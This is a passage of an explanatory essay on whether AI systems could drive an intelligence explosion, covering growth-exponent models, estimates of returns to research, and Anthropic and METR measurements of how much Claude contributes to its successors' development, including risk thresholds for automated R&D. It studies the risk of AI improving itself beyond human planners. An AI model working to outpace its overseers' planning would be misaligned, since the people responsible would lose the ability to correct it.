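These findings fit the conjecture but give it only weak support. The models that stalled while revising their own answers lacked a reliable way to check them, which could explain the stalling just as well. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine had tests, and they kept improving without access to the internals of the model they ran on. Evolution produced human brains from much simpler ones, and none of the animals involved had a complete description of itself to simulate. Human engineers build AI without a description of their own brains. A machine could likewise treat its successor as a separate object, change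 its training and measure the result. Self-knowledge would probably shorten the search, because a machine that could predict the effect of a change would have to try fewer of them.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang could reply that such a machine would still depend on outside tests, so its improvement would not be fully autonomous. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman also stresses autonomy. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he points out that chemists can make many of the components of a cell but cannot assemble a living one from simple chemicals, because its processes have to sustain one another. He thinks improving parts of an AI under human direction is similarly far from a process that sustains itself.

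The analogy fairly describes the present. But chemists have to get every process working together before anything lives, whereas AI research already works with people doing it, and machines could take over their jobs one at a time. A machine also doesn't have to be self-sufficient to build something more capable than itself.

### Whether machines can originate new ideas

A test can select only from ideas that have been proposed, and Klainerman doubts that machines will propose the most important ones. He argues that today's AI gets better at goals people have set, such as predicting the next word or writing faster code, whereas the great advances in science replaced the framework people had been working in. He asks what loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, would lead to the discovery of calculus or quantum mechanics. Language models also learn from finished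 texts, which leave out most of the thinking behind them. He therefore expects people to keep supplying the major new ideas in AI for the foreseeable future.

The best evidence against him comes from his own field. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that as many as 10,000 AI agents working together had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. They proved that the equations for fluid flow can break down, producing infinite speeds, even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. In October, OpenAI released hundreds more AI-generated results. These results make it hard to maintain that machines can only repeat what they have read.

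Klainerman accepts that many of the results are correct, but he thinks they show skill at solving existing problems rather than inventing concepts. He contrasts Évariste Galois with another nineteenth-century mathematician, Niels Abel, who proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Galois then explained why by studying the symmetries of an equation's solutions, and his theory transformed algebra. By that standard, the Navier–Stokes result is closer to Abel's work than to Galois's. Klainerman thinks it adds little to the understanding of real fluids, because the flows it involves are so complicated and unphysical.

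People can also supply the ideas for work that AI helps carry out. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster developed a research programme with Levent Alpöge and AI assistance. Klainerman notes that Buckmaster credits the ideas behind it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

Mathematics suits AI because people have already stated the problems and a computer can check a proof. Parts of AI design are similar. Klainerman mentions AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes and tests changes to algorithms, including some that its developers use to train the language model it runs on. If a computer can measure which training algorithm is better, a machine that can find a proof that eluded experts for decades can probably also find a training algorithm they missed. That doesn't mean it could decide what a better AI should be able to do, or think of a new kind of learning system. The agents that Kirgis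 and colleagues tested did all the engineering unaided but chose their experiments badly.

How much this matters depends on how often progress in AI needs an idea like Galois's. Zhang, Hu and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, built on years of work on recurrent networks and attention mechanisms. If even that advance was largely a new combination of known parts, machines that combine and test known parts could make a lot of progress. They might eventually run out of useful combinations, and people would then have to supply the next framework, as Klainerman expects. That could end an intelligence explosion, but by then machines might have built many successors better than themselves.

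Klainerman claims that AI's results don't establish that it can invent concepts, which leaves open whether it will. In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal that year, predicted that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and that it would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman called such confident predictions irresponsible. An AI could largely settle the argument by introducing a concept that mathematicians then used in their own work, as they did with Galois's. In AI research, the equivalent would be a new kind of learning system that no person had proposed and that laboratories adopted because it worked better.

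## Whether each generation of machines speeds up the next

Machines could go on building better machines forever without causing an intelligence explosion, in which improvements come faster and faster. If the first successor took one year to build, the second two and the third four, people would have more time to plan after each one. Improvements would speed up only if the machines' capacity for research grew faster than the difficulty of the research.

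### What the exponent decides

Let A stand for the capability of an AI system, and suppose that A alone determines how fast the system improves. The usual equation is:

Rate of change of A = k × A^r

Here k is a constant, and the exponent r sets how strongly capability affects the speed of improvement. When r is 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, but it also has twice as far to go to double again, so every doubling takes the same time. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and when r is above 1, each takes less time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes two years.

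| r | First four doublings, in years | Time to become about 1,000 times as capable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2,046 years |
| 0.5 | 2, 2.8, 4, 5.7 | 150 years |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.4, 1, 0.7 | 6.6 years |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |

Growth is exponential when r is exactly 1 and singular when r is above 1. In singular growth, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, which is 6.8 years when r is 1.5 and 4 years when r is 2. Capability would pass every finite level before that period ends.

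In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) was not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Something would stop the process first, much as a shortage of food stops a population from growing exponentially. But the equation could still be a good guide for a while, and if r is well above 1, even a short time is enough for an enormous change.

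### Why AI labour raises the exponent

Economists usually reach this equation from a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995:

Growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

In Jones's model, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 62%. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29%, so with a fixed number of researchers, growth can only slow down.

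Suppose that AI does all the research, and let A be the amount of research it can do on a given set of chips. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. With the same figures, the extra researchers raise the growth rate by 62% and the greater difficulty of finding new ideas cuts it by 29%, so the net increase is about 15%. In the first equation, r rises from 1 − β, or 0.5, with a fixed number of researchers to 1 + λ − β, or 1.2.

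AI labour always raises the exponent by λ, but the exponent passes 1, and growth accelerates, only if λ is larger than β. If β were 0.9 and λ were 0.7, the exponent would rise from 0.1 to 0.8, and progress would still slow down.

Ord points out that this is really a labour explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also put some of its effort into becoming more intelligent.

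### Generation time

In these equations improvement is continuous, but AI improves in steps. Developers have to train, test and deploy each new model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one such cycle the generation time, and shows that it matters more than the size of each improvement.

Suppose every generation takes six months and adds the square of the system's current capability. A system that starts at 10 reaches 110, then 12,210, then 149 million, and exceeds 10¹⁶ after two years. In the continuous equation, growth in proportion to the square of capability means r is 2, which produces a singularity. With separate generations, capability grows much faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of generations fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

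Ord proves that growth in steps is singular only if it meets two conditions:

1. Generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Ord names this the Zeno condition, since Zeno's paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.
2. Capability rises above every finite level if the generations continue forever.

Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. A million generations would take only about 14 years, but the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity, however much each generation adds to capability. If the nth generation took 1 ÷ n^1.01 years instead, infinitely many would finish within about 101 years. There would then be a singularity even if the nth generation added only 1/n to capability.

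The first million generations take 14.4 years in one case and 13.5 in the other. Someone who watched all of them could easily miss the difference, even though only one process has a singularity. Ord concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out such an explosion from measurements over a limited period unless they already know what form the growth takes.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example of a singularity in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years while people do the research, and AI researchers running on those computers then take over. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would be complete by the end of the fourth year.

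Hans Moravec later showed that a singularity doesn't require speed to double with each generation of machines. It would also occur if the nth generation were n² times as fast as the first. If the first generation took two years, all the later ones would follow within 16 months. If the nth generation were only n times as fast, there would be no singularity.

If no generation can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make a new chip, Solomonoff's first four doublings still take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, but every later one also takes 3 months. By the end of year 4, the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, instead of infinitely fast. After that, their speed doubles four times a year, which multiplies it by 16 annually.

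Ord thinks some such floor is very likely. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology might take decades to design, and a better way to train a model takes months. An AI can improve the software around a model in seconds, but that software accounts for only a small part of the AI's ability as a researcher, so those gains would probably run out soon. He therefore thinks progress could plausibly accelerate while AI took over the research, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. The default in his analysis is faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity, because this requires only that gains grow more than in proportion to capability.

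In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) found a similar speed limit using a reproduction number, like the one for an infectious disease. The number compares how much an improvement in AI helps later research with how much harder that research has become. When the number is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. If it is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, those effects can grow by at most half every six months, however many researchers and chips the laboratory adds.

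A minimum time per generation might not help human planners much. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and then sped it up no further, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress.

### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Researchers can test whether λ is larger than β without measuring either. When technology grows steadily, λ ÷ β, called the returns to research, equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. If this ratio is above 1, each doubling of research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI researchers, which is more than enough to double research effort again.

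Eth and Davidson (2025) used this approach in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* and concluded that the loop could overcome diminishing returns without more chips. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compared their estimate with his own and with others by Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill.

| Estimate | Central figure | Range |
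|---|---|---|
| Several kinds of software, Eth and Davidson | None | 1 to 4 |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision, Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Recent AI models, Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer chess, Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the central figures are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend well below it. Tadepalli's own figure is based on AI becoming about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the staff of leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. A small error in either number could change whether that figure is above 1.

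Tadepalli also thinks a high ratio is not enough. In Jones's model, enough first-year computer science students could replace the world's best AI researcher, which Tadepalli finds implausible. He therefore divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary, and asks how fast AI is learning to do more of them. Suppose research consists of ten equal tasks and AI does nine of them instantly and for free. People can all move to the tenth task, but research then goes only ten times as fast, and it gets no faster until AI learns that task too. If AI learns all the tasks but becomes no more efficient, the same chips have to do more work, and progress also slows down. Research keeps accelerating only if AI both learns new tasks and becomes more efficient fast enough.

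Tadepalli measured how quickly AI learns new tasks using the time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimated that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the research work that still needs people. By this measure, AI is learning new tasks more than three times as fast as an explosion requires, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck.

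Tadepalli drew his inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and an explosion followed in 49% of the draws. That figure mostly reflects how little anyone knows about efficiency, and he warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of the fastest fifth produced one.

The result for new tasks may be too optimistic, because it assumes that the hardest research tasks are simply the longest. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed at choosing and judging experiments, which differs from fixing software in more than length. Ord notes that an AI's time horizon could even become infinite without the AI matching people in general, because an infinite horizon would mean only that it never fails at the kinds of task in the test.

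Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated how much each new model would have to raise a laboratory's research output for progress to accelerate. They estimated that doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms raises a model's score on an index of AI capabilities by about 4.5 points, and that the returns to research are about 1. A gain of 4.5 points must therefore more than double research output, so each point has to add about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

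Cunningham and colleagues then compared gains in model scores with gains in engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than a Claude model from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only people's work, which is just part of research.

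But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the benefit of each point is probably rising. If the first twelve points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, each of the last four would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. So the calculation is decent evidence that progress was not self-reinforcing for most of that period, but much weaker evidence about the end of it. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's nine authors, wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

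Tadepalli's ratio also depends on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli counted only staff, but Cunningham and colleagues also count computing power, and cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. If computing power growing at that rate made up half of research effort, the ratio would fall from 1.07 to about 0.9, and progress would slow.

### Whether more researchers can make up for scarce chips

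AI systems that do research need chips to run their experiments as well as to run themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of its models. If the experiments are indispensable, a laboratory that added a million AI researchers but no chips would still be limited by how many experiments it could run.

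*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives two opposite estimates of how well research labour can replace computing power. In its main model, labour and computing power were strong substitutes, so researchers could make up for scarce chips by thinking harder about fewer experiments. In its second model, which accounted for the growing size of the experiments that the most advanced AI requires, labour could hardly replace chips at all.

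The disagreement is largely about whether researchers can learn what works from experiments on small models. If they can, each improvement in efficiency means an experiment needs less computing, so the same chips can run more experiments. If only a full-sized model will do, the number of chips limits how often researchers can test an idea. Both results depend on scarce data about laboratories' computing and wages, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

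All the estimates of returns come from years in which training runs were also growing rapidly. Gundlach and colleagues found that training efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If some improvements help only when a laboratory has more computing power, these estimates will overstate how far AI could get by improving software on the same chips.

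Eth and Davidson accept that training a new system from scratch takes months, but they think AI could find ways to shorten each round. Ord considered the same idea and expects training time to reach a lower limit eventually.

Even with plenty of chips, it may be impossible to use all the researchers at once. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers arrive today, they will not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test an improvement before they know what to try next. Copies of one model may also repeat one another's work, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did.

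Better tools for dividing up the work would help. If they improved as fast as the number of AI researchers grew, the technological explosion would happen as usually predicted. If they improved more slowly, it would take longer, and if they improved slowly enough, AI would raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied which of these outcomes is likely. He still expects automated research to produce an explosion, but thinks the usual evidence for one is incomplete.

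A shortage of chips also matters less if machines can help to make more of them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled an economy in which progress in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other fields led to a singularity within six years. Ord's argument implies that a real economy could not reach a singularity, because its generation times could not shrink to zero. The result still suggests that small contributions from other fields could be enough to make progress accelerate.

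Forethought, a research organisation, gave rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. It put them at about 50% for software, 65% for better chip designs and manufacturing methods, and 80% for producing more chips. These odds are judgements rather than measurements, and the highest went to the loop that involves the least invention.

The economists Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that machines able to do all production, and so replicate themselves, would dramatically raise the economy's growth rate even if they never designed anything better. Self-improvement alone might not transform growth. Copying may therefore matter more than Good's argument suggests, though factories and chip plants take much longer to build than software does to write.

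### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that Good, Chalmers and Bostrom gave too little evidence for the growth their arguments need. He disputes Bostrom's claim about recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for how hard a system is to improve. According to *Summary*, an online digest of the paper, Bostrom assumed that the intelligence of AI systems had been doubling every 18 months. If people's effort had been constant, each doubling would mean the systems had become twice as easy to improve.

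Suppose a system works on improving itself, so that doubling its capability doubles the effort going into improvement. If doubling its capability also makes it twice as easy to improve, it improves four times as fast. In the growth equation, r is then 2, as in Solomonoff's example.

Thorstad replies that recalcitrance has been rising. Over fifty years computers became vastly more powerful, but he argues that each increase in power added less intelligence than the one before. Treating people's effort as constant is also wrong, since chips kept improving at a steady rate only because ever more people worked on them. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), an earlier reply to Bostrom, considers a system that becomes twice as hard to improve whenever its capability doubles. The extra difficulty would cancel out the extra effort, so r would be 0 and there would be no explosion.

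This convincingly answers Bostrom's figure, but it doesn't show that an explosion is unlikely. Jones's model already includes diminishing returns, represented by β, and growth can still accelerate if λ is larger than β. Thorstad himself counts diminishing returns as one of several reasons for doubt rather than a decisive one, and asks those who expect an explosion to supply the evidence.

His argument about computer power also depends on how one measures intelligence. In Ord's example, chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the usual rating scale. That scale is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a particular player. The same progress can therefore look like a diminishing return on one scale and a constant return on the other. Ord shows that switching between two such scales never turns singular growth into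 ordinary growth, but it can change whether growth looks faster than exponential.

Thorstad has a stronger case about how long rapid improvement would last. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot quickly picks the apples it can reach and leaves the rest to people until somebody builds a taller robot. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could cause a short growth spurt. If half the cost of training a model comes from a step that AI can improve and half from a step that it can't, even making the first step free would only double efficiency.

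Burtsev's model gives a similar result. A system can have a reproduction number above 1 for a time, then fall back below it as the remaining ideas get harder, unless a new approach opens up more ideas. Whether such a spurt would matter depends on its size. If AI became only twice as efficient before the easy ideas ran out, few people would call it an explosion, but a thousandfold gain could leave human planners far behind before it ended.

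### Measurements that would settle the exponent

The most direct test would be to let AI improve its own software on a fixed set of chips, without human help, and record how long each doubling of efficiency takes. If the first doubling took eight months, r would be about 1.2 if the second took seven months and about 0.8 if it took nine. An error of a month could therefore make a process that is speeding up appear to be slowing down, so the test would need several doublings to be of much use.

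Nobody can run that test properly until AI can do all of the research. For now, the most useful number is probably the rate at which the most advanced models are becoming more efficient. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, while knowing all his other inputs would remove 24%. Outsiders have only rough estimates of the rate because companies have released little information about the computing used to train models since 2024.

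Cunningham and colleagues list other figures that companies could publish, including how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. They also suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power to test directly whether one can replace the other. A cheaper version would use AI agents in place of people. It would be cheaper still for a company to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

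Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed period. The results would show how large a group can get before additional agents start to repeat each other's work. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how much that size can change.

Measuring a single laboratory might not be enough to tell whether progress will speed up, because laboratories learn from each other. Suppose two similar laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own improvements and gain another 0.6 from the other's. Neither would accelerate alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.2. An investigator who counted only one laboratory's own improvements would wrongly conclude that progress would slow down.

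*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, points out that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily shorten the next, so generation time needs to be measured separately. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report how long their generations take, especially for the two main stages of training. If those times fell from a year to six months and then to three, the next reports would show whether they were approaching a minimum.

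## How much of their successors AI systems design today

Shorter generations alone would not show that machines were driving their own development, because people might have become quicker at building them. It also matters how much of the work on each new model is done by earlier models.

A laboratory makes a new model in six main steps. The table shows roughly how Anthropic says it divided them between Claude and its staff in the first half of 2026.

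| Step | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing research questions | Suggested ideas | Decided which problems mattered |
| Designing experiments | Planned experiments towards a set goal | Set the goal and the way to score it |
| Writing code | Wrote most of it | Directed and reviewed it |
| Running training | Found faults and made code faster | Oversaw the training |
| Judging results | Looked for bugs and graded some work | Decided which results to trust |
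| Deciding release | Had no say | Made the decision |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, measures how this work is divided between people and AI. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no person is involved. The levels just above AL0 cover assistance and collaboration. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. If an engineer asks an AI why a training job keeps crashing and then checks its answer, that is about AL4. An AI that noticed the crash, fixed it and restarted the job without being asked would be at AL5.

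By Anthropic's measure, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was.

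The rise since February is probably too large to be an artefact of the grading, but the 26% is less certain because one version of Claude graded the work of other versions. The figure also measures the share of tasks rather than progress, and fixing a hundred crashed jobs may contribute less to the next model than one good decision about how to train it.

### Running experiments and choosing them

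AI does best when someone has already set the goal. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI as much as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so real training runs have not become 52 times as fast.

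Agents can also design experiments if they have a score to aim for. Anthropic had a group of them work on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0% meant performing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

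Anthropic's agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had to write a whole research paper and did much worse. Much of the difference is probably due to the score, which let Anthropic's agents check after each experiment whether it had helped.

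Anthropic tested judgement more directly by finding 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude when the researcher had chosen the wrong next step. It asked various models what they would have done instead. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

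These were all cases where the researcher had done badly. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next move was good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So an AI could help a researcher who is about to waste a day, but a laboratory that always followed its advice would often replace a good decision with a worse one.

METR's work on time horizons points to a similar gap. Anthropic noted in June that these horizons had been doubling roughly every four months, and that Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for AI research were still growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon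 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and the METR staff who scored them judged none useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing good tests is part of building better AI, because developers train and select models by their test results. A laboratory that left test design to AI could quickly improve its models at the wrong things. The models' failure at this step is therefore good evidence that people still had an essential job in late 2026.

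Anthropic doubts that this job will hold up progress for long. It argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If so, a few people with good judgement could direct a large amount of automated work. But they would have to judge far more results than before, and some of Anthropic's staff already produce more ideas than the company can pursue.

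### Why more code need not mean faster research

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's shared codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

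Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours reading, thinking and talking to colleagues. If an AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the same work takes 22.5 hours instead of 40, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research could only double in speed, a limit known as Amdahl's law.

In this example, the amount of code could at most double if each piece of research still needed the same amount. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that people now write more code for each piece of research, perhaps because they test ideas they would once have dismissed. Some of the extra code is useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would probably never have assigned someone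 to it for that long, so counting the fixes as four years of saved research would be a mistake.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless argued that the eightfold rise implies a large gain. In every standard economic model Kwa tried, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output if each line of code is as good as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. In a discussion of Kwa's note, one reader described testing more product ideas at lower cost but finding good ones about as often as before. The estimate also depends on the assumption about quality, and an AI may use fifty lines where a person would have used twenty.

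Der Spiegel (2026) reported that Anthropic's developers must check Claude's code line by line because Claude too often invents something that doesn't work. Anthropic describes human review as a new bottleneck, and has an automated reviewer read proposed changes first, which saves people work. In a test on past code, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's website.

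Asking people how much AI helps them has not produced a reliable figure either. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 people about Mythos Preview, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked for basic details, including what the question was and how long people spent answering it. In a wider survey by METR (2026), respondents said AI made them a median of 3 times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. This gap could arise if people use AI mostly on low-value tasks.

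An experiment would be better, but METR (2026) found one hard to run. Developers had to do some of their work without AI, and more and more of them refused to take part. Those who remained probably benefited least from AI, so the experiment would understate the gain. METR also could not measure time properly when a developer had several agents working at once.

Surveys are no more reliable as evidence that a company's AI is *not* doing much research. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR replied in May that the survey was too small and poorly framed, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also said that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could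 do all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

Measuring how fast the models improve is more promising than measuring how busy people feel. METR did this from August to October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spending eleven weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main estimates.

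| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the company's progress since then look faster than it was. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Including Anthropic's unreleased models also affects how the data can be interpreted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could explain the data by a single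 jump at Mythos, with no lasting change in the pace of progress.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers reported "signs of life".

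Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a plausible reason, but the redactions leave the public with fairly good evidence that progress accelerated and very little evidence of why. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined, and had dropped a planned check of how Anthropic divided its computing between safety and capabilities.

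AI progress has accelerated before without much help from automated research. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its capabilities index nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time developers began training models to reason at length before answering. That was almost a year before Claude could do much of Anthropic's coding. The earlier jump can't explain the new one, because METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, but it shows that a better training method can nearly double the pace. Another such method could have done so in late 2025.

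If AI really did cause most of the doubling, it must be helping researchers enormously. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing. If each used to supply half the gains and computing has not sped up, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double.
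2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments have not increased faster than before, tripling the rate of discovery takes about nine times as much research labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra's rough estimate for late 2026 is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelve times from its internal models, which is roughly consistent with a tenfold gain in labour. But the survey evidence is too weak to confirm a tenfold gain, and a gain that large is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI could not yet contribute much to the most important work by itself. Both could be true if AI has sped up everything around that work. Alternatively, something other than AI may have caused more of the acceleration than METR guessed, in which case the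 gain in labour could be much smaller.

The difference matters because Anthropic has set itself a threshold, which it reaches if the pace doubles and AI is plausibly the cause. In its public risk report in August, the company said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2, judged it more likely too high than too low, and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, but the measurements are too uncertain to distinguish that from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

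### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the part played by algorithms

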